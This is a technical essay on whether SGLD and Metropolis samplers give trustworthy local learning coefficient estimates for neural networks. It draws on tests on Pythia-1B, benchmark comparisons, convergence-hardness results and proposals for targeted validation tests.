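The predictions changed along with the weights. Even with the smaller standard step, the KL divergence was 78 times the limit. A large displacement needn't be a problem in itself, since the weights of a deep linear network can move far along a valley without changing the output.

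The displacement comes almost entirely from the noise that SGLD adds. Over 160 steps at ε = 10⁻⁵, the noise moves each weight by about √(160 × 10⁻⁵) = 0.04, while a typical weight in these tests is about 0.013. Longer chains would move farther. At γ = 100, the localization lets a weight spread with a standard deviation of 0.1 in a flat direction, nearly eight times its typical size.

Depending on the settings, the LLC estimates were also negative for 21 to 24 of the 24 combinations of component and training stage. With the smaller standard step, the median estimate was −172. The full model's loss fell from 1.38 to 0.81 during sampling, so the chains had found weights with a lower loss than the trained ones.

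The choice of loss probably explains some of this. The test's loss counts only positions where a closing bracket comes next, but Pythia-1B was trained to predict every token and often expects an opening bracket. A chain can therefore reduce the loss just by making opening brackets less likely. People usually estimate LLCs with the training loss. The trained weights should be closer to a minimum of that loss, so negative estimates should be less common. The displacement would be much the same with either loss.

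Stronger localization keeps the chains inside the region, but in practice they then sample only the prior. Ji and colleagues calculate that limiting the weights' movement to 5% of their typical size takes a γ of about 700,000. At that γ and nβ = 636, the data constrain the weights more tightly than the localization does only in directions where the curvature exceeds about 1,100.

The region also limits the estimate, because the estimate is nβ times the average rise in loss. If the loss is the KL divergence from the original predictions, that rise can't exceed 0.02 inside the region, so at nβ = 636 the estimate can't exceed 12.7. An estimate of 1,000 would require an nβ of at least 50,000.

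### Removing the loss gradient

Ji and colleagues also ran a null control, repeating SGLD with exactly the same random noise but without the loss gradient, so the chain had no information about the data. They used the weak settings in the table, which they had used for a large sweep of the whole network, rather than the standard ones.

For the full model at the end of training, the average sampled loss was 10.56 with the gradient and 11.59 without it. Guessing at random among the model's 50,304 tokens would give a loss of 10.83. Both chains had therefore destroyed the model's ability to do the task, and the gradient prevented only about a tenth of the increase in loss. At a typical step, the gradient term was about 100,000 times smaller than the noise.

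The control shows that these samples were mostly noise. It doesn't show that samples at the standard settings were too, where the gradient was strong enough to bring the full model's loss below its starting value.

### Tracking a feature with the wrong samples

The sweep produced 49,588 estimates for every component, every layer and the full model at all 154 stages, on two versions of the task. Ji and colleagues compared the components' estimates with how a feature the model has to learn developed during training. This feature is the distance back to the last unmatched opening bracket. A linear readout from an early layer explained 23% of the variance in this distance before training, 64% at step 2,000 and 59% at the end.

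For each component, they correlated its estimates over training with the accuracy of this readout. The table gives the median over all 144 components.

| Measurement | Whole of training | Time trend removed | Changes between adjacent stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD estimate | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Curvature (Fisher trace) | 0.38 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Size of the loss gradient | 0.27 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
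| Effect of zero-ablation | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

By the first two columns, SGLD passed this test and the other measurements failed it. Yet SGLD's chains were far outside the region and hardly responded to the loss gradient. They also hadn't settled, since the loss was still rising in about 90% of the recorded runs. A sampler can therefore track a known structure without sampling its target distribution.

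Weight size accounts for part of the correlation. Noise of a fixed size does more damage to a component with small weights, and the weights change size during training. The inverse of a component's typical weight size, which takes no sampling to compute, correlated at 0.51 with the readout once the time trend was removed. Controlling for weight size lowered the SGLD estimate's correlation from 0.60 to 0.46.

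For the full model, the noise always raised the loss to nearly the same high value, so the estimate was roughly a constant minus the loss before sampling. Its correlation with that loss was −0.99, so a plot of the estimate over training would have looked like the loss curve upside down.

The position of the readout is another reason for doubt. Only the 27 components in the first three layers can affect what it measures. But the median correlation of 0.75 means that at least 72 of the 144 components had a correlation that high, so at least 45 of those are in later layers and play no part in computing the feature. Much of the correlation must come from changes that affect the whole model. Within the 27 early components, the estimates were somewhat more specific. At the end of training, they had a correlation of 0.59 with how much the readout worsened when Ji and colleagues ablated each component.

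The correlation between adjacent stages is a stricter test, because slow trends largely cancel. It also magnifies random errors, and each estimate came from only two short chains, so a result of 0.05 doesn't rule out a real connection. A more decisive test would be to run the chains without the loss gradient at all 154 stages, as Ji and colleagues did at four. If pure noise also gave a correlation near 0.75, the correlation would not come from the posterior.

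### Metropolis sampling

Ji and colleagues' replacement measurement used the KL divergence from the trained model's own predictions as the loss K. This makes the trained weights an exact minimum, so the estimate can't be negative. They measured each displacement u in units of the typical size of its weight matrix, and used a Gaussian prior with standard deviation r = 0.1 in these units.

They sampled with a Metropolis method instead of SGLD. From the current displacement u, it proposes

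√(1 − a²) u + a r ξ,

where ξ is standard Gaussian noise and a = 0.9. It always accepts the proposal if K falls. If K rises by ΔK, it accepts with probability exp(−τΔK), where τ = 1,000 takes the place of nβ. The proposals alone would leave the prior unchanged, and the accept-or-reject step adds the effect of the loss, so the long-run distribution is exactly the target. Each step uses all 128 strings, so there is no minibatch noise. Every component passed convergence checks on four chains, with longer runs where necessary.

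Ji and colleagues then ranked the components by this estimate and by the KL divergence caused by zero-ablating each one, using both bracket strings and brackets in natural text.

| Rank correlation of the estimate with | Bracket strings | Natural text |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation effect, all components | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Ablation effect, attention heads only | 0.51 | −0.18 |
| Ablation effect, with displacements in absolute units | 0.86 | 0.56 |
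| Fisher trace | 0.997 | 0.999 |

On natural text, the estimate mostly stopped agreeing with ablation. Some of the mechanism seems to operate there, since removing the stack directions lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 58.2%. However, the natural text had only 177 scored positions, compared with 5,493 in the bracket strings, and Ji and colleagues hadn't identified the circuit on such text.

Agreement depends strongly on the choice of units. When the prior gave every weight the same absolute spread of 0.001 (third row), agreement was much better on both kinds of text, though this also changed the overall size of the displacements. There is no obvious reason to prefer either choice of units, so the figure of 0.64 partly reflects how the researchers measured distance in weight space.

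### Does the estimate add anything to curvature?

The Fisher trace is the sum of the curvatures of K in all directions, and computing it requires no sampler. Its correlation of 0.997 with the Metropolis estimate follows from the quadratic formula for localized estimates, with τr² replacing nβ/γ. Here τr² is only 10, and most curvatures are small enough that the estimate is close to τr²/2 times their sum. Accordingly, in a panel of 18 components, doubling τ multiplied the estimates by 1.95, and doubling r multiplied them by 3.86.

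So the Metropolis samples were also close to the prior, like those from the strongly localized SGLD runs. Unlike those runs, the Metropolis method sampled a precisely defined target and measured the rise in loss from an exact minimum. The average rise under small random perturbations is useful, but it reflects total curvature.

At larger τ, the estimate should reflect the number of directions that the data constrain rather than the total curvature. Ji and colleagues calculated the quadratic estimate in this range from the spectrum of curvatures. It grew about fourfold with each tenfold increase in τr² between 10⁴ and 10⁶, and faster beyond that. It would have leveled off if the constrained directions were clearly separated from the free ones. These components therefore have no definite number of constrained directions over this range, and any count depends on the chosen temperature.

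The quadratic approximation leaves out flatter directions, which are the reason for using an LLC. Inside the region, these directions made almost no difference. At r = 0.1, the average rise in loss was typically within 0.7% of the approximation. At r = 0.4, where the MLP chains had left the region, the Metropolis estimate for one MLP was 44% higher than the quadratic estimate.

This is good evidence that the estimate provides almost no information beyond curvature where Ji and colleagues could sample reliably. It is weaker evidence about the LLC itself, which concerns the limit as τ grows. When they ran another exact sampler at values of τ up to a million, most of its failures to converge occurred when τ was at least 100,000 or the radius was the largest tested.

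Curvature followed the components' causal roles over training, but mostly through a trend shared across the model. Between adjacent stages, changes in a component's Fisher trace had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its ablation effect, after controlling for loss, weight size and training step. Replacing the component's own ablation effect with the median over all components gave nearly the same value, 0.50.

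A much simpler measurement tracked the ablation effect more closely. Ji and colleagues scaled a component's output slightly up and down and measured the curvature along that direction. Changes in this curvature had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the ablation effect. The close match is unsurprising because ablation scales the same output all the way to zero.

The count of constrained directions tracked the ablation effect worst inside the circuit, where the mechanism was best understood. At τr² = 10⁶, changes in the count correlated with changes in the ablation effect at 0.47 for components outside the circuit, but only 0.09 for those inside it. Ji and colleagues attribute this to circuit components growing stronger along directions that the data already constrained. Each direction can add at most 1/2 to the estimate, so further growth along it barely changes the estimate.

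### Heads that stand in for each other

The eight heads in layer 0 are partly redundant, which is a different kind of known structure. At step 32,000, ablating all eight together lowered the contrast by 2.80, while the effects of ablating them one at a time added up to only 0.08.

An LLC could in principle detect such redundancy. Ji and colleagues give the example of an output a + b − ab at a = b = 1. Setting either number alone to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero makes it 0. If a moves by u and b by v, the squared error is u²v², which has an LLC of 1/2. If only one of them can move, the error stays at zero and the LLC is 0. The joint LLC is therefore larger than the sum of the two separate LLCs.

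At step 32,000, the measured joint estimate for the eight heads was instead slightly lower than the sum of their separate estimates (1.80 versus 1.84). The quadratic formula predicts a small deficit like this whenever components constrain the same directions. Someone with only these numbers would not have guessed that the heads could replace each other.

Another measurement weakly detected interactions beyond curvature. Instead of using a sampler, Ji and colleagues deliberately scaled the outputs of two components together by small amounts and measured the part of the change in predictions that neither component could produce alone. On three fresh sets of strings, this quantity had a partial correlation over training of 0.14 to 0.16 with the non-additive effect of ablating both components, compared with about 0.05 for control pairs.

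### How far the criticism reaches

These results come from one model and one synthetic task, and the chains were short and used plain SGLD. For models of this size, researchers usually use the RMSProp-preconditioned version, which Hitchcock and Hoogland found more reliable on large deep linear networks. For example, Gordon, Baker and colleagues used it in *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) to estimate susceptibilities in Pythia-1.4B. They took 100 draws from each of four chains, 160 steps apart, so each chain was about 100 times as long as those of Ji and colleagues.

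The target distribution may itself be the problem, and longer chains or better step sizes would only bring the sampler closer to it. *Towards Spectroscopy* used γ = 300 and nβ = 10. With these settings, even a perfect sampler would spread the weights with a standard deviation of about 0.058 in every direction with a curvature well below 30. If the weights of Pythia-1.4B are about as large as those in the tests on Pythia-1B, that is more than four times their typical size. Checking this would take little compute, since it only requires comparing the predictions of a few sampled models with those of the original.

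Users of the standard method do not seem to have published a reply as of early December 2026. *Patterning in Practice*, published two months before the Pythia-1B study, had already acknowledged that the relationship between its samples and the localized posterior is "not under good theoretical control", and that susceptibility estimates are unbiased only in the limit of infinite data. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, published the same month as the Pythia-1B study, used a localization of only γ = 1 for its particle network.

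*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) provides the best independent support for LLC estimates at this scale. The true LLC of a large transformer is unknown, so Urdshals, Lau and colleagues compared estimates for the Pythia models with how far the models can be compressed, for instance by storing each weight less precisely. The two were closely correlated, and in some cases the relationship was linear, which suggests that the estimates measure a real property of the models. But rounding the weights is itself a small perturbation, so a sampler that mostly added noise might show a similar correlation. Repeating the comparison with the loss gradient removed from the sampler would help to distinguish the two explanations.

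## What a passed test supports, and why no general test can be prescribed

Known-structure tests now exist for models with anywhere from one weight to a billion, but they support quite different conclusions. The table compares the main tests, and its last column refers to the three questions from the first section: whether the code is right, whether the chain reaches its target distribution, and whether the estimate reflects the structure of interest.

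| Case and size | Known answer | Precision | Test quantity | Null control | Outcome | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses solved by hand, 1–2 weights | LLC, localized average, sometimes the step-size error | Exact | LLC estimate | None | Within 1% of the prediction for w²; up to 75% too low for the flattest losses | All three |
| Deep linear networks, up to 100 million weights | LLC at chosen weights | Exact | LLC estimate | None | Mean error near zero at the best step size | Structure, if that means the LLC |
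| Labels from a teacher network, 521 weights | One posterior draw per dataset | Exact, apart from label noise | Error on new inputs | None | Some chains merged with the teacher's, others got stuck | Code and target |
| Toy model of superposition, 18 weights | LLCs, and when the posterior switches solution | Derived numbers | LLC estimate, share of samples | None | LLCs 6–17% too high; switch about where predicted | Structure |
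| Attention heads in a two-layer transformer | Role of each head | Categories | LLC over training | None | Curves grouped by role | Structure |
| Dictionary features in GPT-2 small | Features differ from random directions | Two groups | LLC estimate | 500 random directions | 0.4% misclassified, against 1% without a sampler | Structure |
| Percolation, 15 million weights | Effect of retraining | Direction only | Susceptibility | None | Correct direction | Structure |
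| Colliding particles, 433,000 weights | When the network learned collisions | Approximate time | Susceptibility | None | Right time for the heads, no signal for the full network | Structure |
| Bracket circuit, 1 billion weights | Roles of components, timing of a feature | Categories and a curve | LLC estimate | Loss gradient removed | Tracked the feature while far from the trained model | Target (failed), structure |

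The known answers get less precise as the models get more realistic. One can distinguish coding errors from sampling errors only when the loss has a handful of weights. In Pythia-1B, only roles and timings are known independently, and a sampler can agree with those and still be badly wrong. Only two of the nine rows have a null control, and in one of them the control greatly weakened the apparent success.

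### From a known case to a real model

People who rely on a known-structure test usually reason that the sampler's estimate for the real model should be about right because the sampler gave the right answer where the answer was known. They assume that the real model resembles the test case in the ways that matter to a sampler, and that the researcher runs the sampler the same way on both.

The first premise requires that the sampler got the right answer for the right reason. Plain SGLD was accurate on large deep linear networks only at step sizes where many runs diverged, which suggests that two errors cancelled. There is no reason to expect them to cancel to the same extent on another model.

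A failed test can also mislead, because a known fact about the data tests a sampler only if the network's posterior should reflect that fact. For example, an infinite lattice starts to percolate at an occupation probability of about 0.593, but *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* reports nothing special near that value in the estimates for the percolation data. This probably has little to do with the sampler, because the transition is sharp only in an infinite lattice and the network saw lattices of 16 × 16 sites.

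The resemblance between the cases is harder to establish, and the best argument for it doesn't depend on the details of any particular network.

### The robust-signals argument

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who has worked on LLC estimation from the start, at first expected it to fail in large models. He doubts that anyone will ever accurately sample the full posterior of a large network. But in AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a 2024 podcast interview, he explained that LLC estimation may not require this. The LLC may depend on fairly robust signals in the posterior, which sampling with little compute can pick up even if it gets most of the detail wrong. The main evidence for this was the accuracy of the estimates for deep linear networks, which surprised him.

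In the quadratic formula, a direction that the data constrain tightly adds 1/2 to the estimate whether its curvature is 1 or 10. This makes it plausible that the chain can give a good estimate without finding distant minima or reproducing the exact shape of the distribution, as long as it moves far enough along each constrained direction for the rising loss to limit its movement.

Murfet cautioned that results on deep linear networks may not carry over to networks with nonlinearities, which are more degenerate. Murfet told AXRP that "we have basically no idea" whether the estimates are accurate for language models. The absolute values are most likely wrong. Murfet puts more trust in changes over training, partly because the estimate does jump when a deep linear network goes through a known transition.

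Some later evidence supports this distinction. Ji and colleagues ran SGLD on each of Pythia-1B's 144 components. Averaging the loss over only the last 60 steps of each chain, instead of the whole chain, typically raised the estimates by 89%, except for those already near zero. But the ranking of the components hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.994 between the two versions. These chains had moved far from the trained weights and mostly hadn't settled, so a ranking can be very stable without providing any information about the local posterior.

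I would also be wary of trusting changes over training too much.

If every curvature in a network doubles, the true LLC stays the same, but an estimate at fixed settings rises because more directions become steep enough to count. In Pythia-1B, the quadratic estimate grew roughly as the 0.6 power of τr² (the counterpart of nβ/γ) for τr² between 10⁴ and 10⁶. In the formula, scaling all the curvatures has the same effect as scaling τr² by the same factor, so doubling them would raise the estimate by about 52%. Ji and colleagues found that the sum of a component's curvatures fell by a median factor of 9.4 during training, before rising again late. If all of a component's curvatures fell by that factor, its estimate would drop by nearly three quarters with no change in its LLC.

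A component's estimate can also change because of changes elsewhere in the network, so a head's LLC estimate may rise even though the head itself has hardly changed. Ji and colleagues built hybrid models that took some weights from one stage of training and the rest from another. They found that a component's own weights accounted for only 21% of the changes in its total curvature, the layers before it for 35%, and the rest of the network, mostly later layers, for 44%.

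### Degeneracy that the benchmark lacks

In deep linear networks the LLC is always half the local codimension, so they contain no minimum that stays flatter than a parabola in every direction. They also lack some kinds of degeneracy that Hitchcock and Hoogland list for ordinary networks. For example, a layer that normalizes its inputs gives the same output when all of them are multiplied by the same positive number. A ReLU neuron that never fires can have any outgoing weights, and its incoming weights can vary freely until they make it fire.

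The last kind creates a flat region surrounded by higher loss. For example, a ReLU neuron whose incoming weights are zero and whose bias is −1 never fires. Small changes to its weights have no effect, and it adds nothing to the LLC. With γ = 1, however, a perfect sampler would spread the bias and each incoming weight by about 1, and the neuron would then fire on a given input of length 1 about 24% of the time. A chain of 50,000 steps with ε = 10⁻⁷ moves each weight by only about 0.07, so the neuron practically never fires. The chain and the perfect sampler would therefore sample different networks, and no test on a deep linear network could reveal the difference.

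Even for smooth losses, a chain's LLC estimate can depend on how long it runs. Larsson gives a heuristic argument for how Langevin dynamics behaves on a loss like x₁⁴x₂², where the LLC is 1/2 on the x₁-axis (away from the origin) and 1/4 on the x₂-axis. A chain on the x₁-axis is pulled toward the x₂-axis with an average strength of 2/x₁, which grows without limit as the chain gets closer. By a rough calculation from this pull, a chain that starts at x₁ = 1 with ε = 10⁻⁷ needs about ten million steps to reach the x₂-axis. Its estimate then falls from around 1/2 toward 1/4. Localization at γ = 1 wouldn't prevent this, since it pulls the chain back with a strength of at most 1 along the way.

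The time needed is proportional to the square of the starting distance, at least until the chain gets close. A run length that is safely short on a benchmark may therefore be too long for a network with smaller weights. Larsson's theory doesn't cover ReLU networks, because it requires a real-analytic loss, which can't have kinks.

### Settings chosen without an answer key

The benchmark results are for samplers whose step sizes were chosen using the true answers. On a real model those answers aren't available, so the user has to rely on the step size the tuning procedure produces.

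*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* used the same criteria for loss traces on two networks but arrived at very different settings, with nβ = 50 for the lattice and 1,385 for the particles, and step sizes that differed by a factor of ten. The paper supports its estimates with the correct predictions about retraining and collisions. Those predictions are reasonable support for the two results, but they provide little evidence about other networks.

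One could make benchmarks more realistic by scoring the whole procedure, including the choice of settings. Someone who doesn't know the true LLCs would choose the settings from loss traces alone, and only then compare the estimates with the true values. The error would probably be larger than the published ones, but it would be the error users face.

### Why no general test can be prescribed

No standard list of tests can certify a sampler for every network. The first obstacle is that exact answers are unavailable for most models, because resolving the singularities of the loss is intractable. Murfet recalled in AXRP that deriving the coefficient of a single model used to take a PhD student and serious algebraic geometry.

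A longer list of test quantities wouldn't solve the problem either. Suppose we divide weight space into ten regions and compare eight averages with their correct values. These comparisons and the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1 give nine equations for ten unknowns, so infinitely many wrong distributions pass. Real weight spaces have far more than ten regions. Each test also misses some errors. For example, the sampler that ignores the data passes every rank test based on the weights alone.

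The right test also depends on what the estimate is for. After Ji and colleagues controlled for loss, weight size and training step, their SGLD estimates still had a correlation of 0.46 with the feature that tracks the last unmatched bracket, while their measurements close to the trained weights had almost no correlation with it. The SGLD sampler, which failed to stay local, is therefore better than the accurate local measurements for seeing when this feature forms, but useless for measuring the geometry around the trained weights.

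Known structures are also a selected group, because researchers know a structure well enough to test against only if they have some other way of finding it, and that way is often simpler. Furman and Lau make this point about their deep linear networks, where each increase in rank already showed up in the training loss and in the size of the combined matrix. People most want a sampler for structures that nothing else reveals, and these are the hardest to test against.

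### Deciding convergence is computationally hard

Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time* that deciding whether an arbitrary chain has converged is computationally hard for every possible diagnostic.

The diagnostic is given a lot of helpful information: the exact rule by which the chain moves, its starting point, and an upper limit on its convergence time. It only has to distinguish a chain that is close to its long-run distribution by step t from one that is still far away at a later step ct. Distance here means the largest difference between the probabilities that the chain's current distribution and its long-run distribution give to the same event.

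Even this problem is as hard as every problem in a class called SZK. One of these is to decide whether two circuits fed with random bits produce nearly the same distribution or clearly different ones. Computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm exists for the hardest problems in this class. To get a feeling for the gap, suppose that a chain is guaranteed to converge within a million steps. The theorem's condition then covers telling a chain that is within 0.2 of its long-run distribution by step 50,000 from one that is still more than 0.3 away at step 125,000. (The theorem is really about how the difficulty grows with the size of the problem, so these numbers are only indicative.)

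Checking convergence is harder if the chain has to converge from every starting point. For example, a chain on strings of n bits might normally jump to a random string at each step, but stay for a long time at any string that solves a given logic puzzle. This chain converges quickly from every start only if the puzzle has no solution, so checking convergence is as hard as proving that no solution exists. This is what Bhatnagar and colleagues mean by coNP-hard. If there is no useful limit on the convergence time, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, which is believed to be harder still.

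These are worst-case results, so they don't show that any particular neural network is difficult. But they make it very unlikely that someone will find an efficient diagnostic that works for all chains. Known-structure tests avoid this problem by using extra information that a diagnostic doesn't have, such as an exact draw from the posterior. They therefore work only where such information exists.

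### Rescaling a layer

Some checks need no solved model because they start from a change whose effect is known. In a ReLU network, one can divide a layer's incoming weights and biases by a positive number α and multiply its outgoing weights by α. This changes neither the function the network computes nor the true LLC.

When Furman and Lau ran this test, the estimate stayed constant, but they had set the step sizes by hand to match the change in the weights. For the change described here, the step size should be ε/α² for the incoming weights and α²ε for the outgoing weights. The paper swaps these two factors. Furman and Lau note that on a real model the sampler would have to learn suitable step sizes itself.

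If the localization is also rescaled to match, the new chain is an exact copy of the old one in different units. Correct code must then pass even if the chain is far from its target, so this version of the test can only find mistakes in the code.

The test becomes more informative if the sampler's settings are left unchanged. At α = 10, plain SGLD effectively uses a step size 100 times larger for the incoming weights and 100 times smaller for the outgoing ones. With RMSProp preconditioning, the factors are still 10 and 1/10, because it divides the step size by the size of the gradient and not by its square. If the estimate doesn't change, it probably doesn't depend much on how fast the chain moves.

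A failure needs careful interpretation because localization with a fixed γ is not invariant to rescaling the weights. At nβ = 72,400 and γ = 1, a direction in the incoming weights with a curvature of 0.001 contributes 0.49 to a perfectly sampled estimate. At α = 0.1, its curvature falls to 0.00001 and its contribution to 0.21. Even a perfect sampler would therefore fail, because the estimate depends on the units of the weights.

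Models without ReLU activations often have a similar symmetry. In a standard attention head, for instance, one can multiply the query weights and biases by a constant and divide the key weights and biases by it.

### Appending parameters with a known contribution

Another check that works on any model is to add parameters that the network doesn't use. Each new parameter a starts at zero and has its own quadratic term, ca²/2, in the loss, so it should add exactly 1/2 to the LLC. A parameter that appears nowhere in the loss should add 0.

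The following numbers are calculated for illustration, not measured in an experiment. Each row adds 1,000 parameters with the same curvature c. The settings are the same as in the example with 2,000 directions: ε = 10⁻⁷, nβ = 72,400, γ = 1, exact gradients, and 50,000 steps with the last tenth kept. The third column uses the formula from Ji and colleagues.

| Curvature c | Added to the true LLC | Added by a perfect sampler | Added by this chain |
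|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 500 | 610 |
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 501 |
| 0.01 | 500 | 499 | 483 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 493 | 145 |
| 0.0001 | 500 | 439 | 17 |
| Unused | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At these settings the sampler is accurate to within about 4% for curvatures between 0.01 and 20. The steps are too large for a curvature of 100, and the run is far too short for curvatures of 0.001 and below. Since the added loss is known exactly, it can be recorded separately, and even a few thousand extra parameters give a clear result in a model with a billion.

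The table is more useful when the network's own curvatures are known. Ji and colleagues estimated the distribution of curvatures for every component of Pythia-1B by repeatedly multiplying the curvature matrix by random vectors, without storing the matrix. If most of a network's curvatures lie below 0.001, a researcher using the settings above would know the chain is too short.

The test can include minibatch noise if each training example's loss gets an extra term aξ, where the ξ are random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 that sum to zero over the dataset. These terms cancel in the full loss but add noise to each minibatch gradient. With a million examples and batches of 500, the second row would rise from 501 to about 632. The terms also matter for adaptive samplers, because without gradient noise, RMSProp preconditioning can badly overestimate a parabola's contribution. The test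 would then indicate a problem that might not apply to the network's real weights.

The test cannot detect a problem in the network itself, because the appended parameters don't interact with it. In the test of SGLD on Pythia-1B at the smaller standard step size, 1,000 appended parameters with a curvature of 30 would have added about 508 to the estimate, close to the correct 500. Yet the median estimate for the real components was −172, and every chain had left the region where predictions are preserved. The test would also miss crossing valleys, walls around dead neurons, and a starting point that isn't a minimum. A researcher could append pairs of parameters with the loss u²v² to imitate a crossing, but that crossing would be designed rather than produced by training.

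### Designing a test for one use

Since no standard list of tests will do, a researcher has to build a test around a particular claim. Suppose the claim is that the query and key matrices of an attention head become constrained in more directions between two training checkpoints. This is more specific than claiming that the LLC estimate is accurate, and only the difference between the estimates at the two checkpoints matters.

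The closest solvable case is the attention head whose exact LLC Varadarajan and colleagues derived. For matrices with 512 rows and 64 columns, their formula gives an LLC of 23,424 when the teacher has rank 32 and 25,272 when it has rank 40. The test checks whether the sampler can detect this rise of 1,848, or about 8%. To make the case realistic, the researcher should match the real head's weight sizes, curvatures and gradient noise as closely as the formula's conditions allow, because the effects of step size and localization depend on absolute distances.

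The null control should remove the claimed cause and keep everything else. One option is to put the head's weights from the earlier stage into the later model and leave them there. If the estimate rises just as much, the rest of the network caused the rise. A run without the loss gradient would show how much of the signal comes from noise alone. For susceptibilities, another control is to measure a randomly shuffled copy of the quantity of interest, which should give a result near zero. This adds almost no computation because, as *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* points out, sampling takes up most of it.

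The researcher then writes down what would count as failure before running anything. With 20 pairs of teachers, for example, the criterion could require the estimate to rise in at least 18 pairs and the average rise to be within 25% of 1,848. Guessing would satisfy the first condition about once in 5,000 attempts. The null control should also have a limit, such as a change of no more than 2%.

Finally, the researcher should choose the sampler's settings on the real model, where no answer is available, and use them unchanged on the solvable case. This reverses the usual order, in which the settings are tuned on the solvable case and may not transfer to the real model. If the sampler fails, the researcher can adjust the settings and try again, but the next attempt needs new teachers because the old ones have become tuning data.
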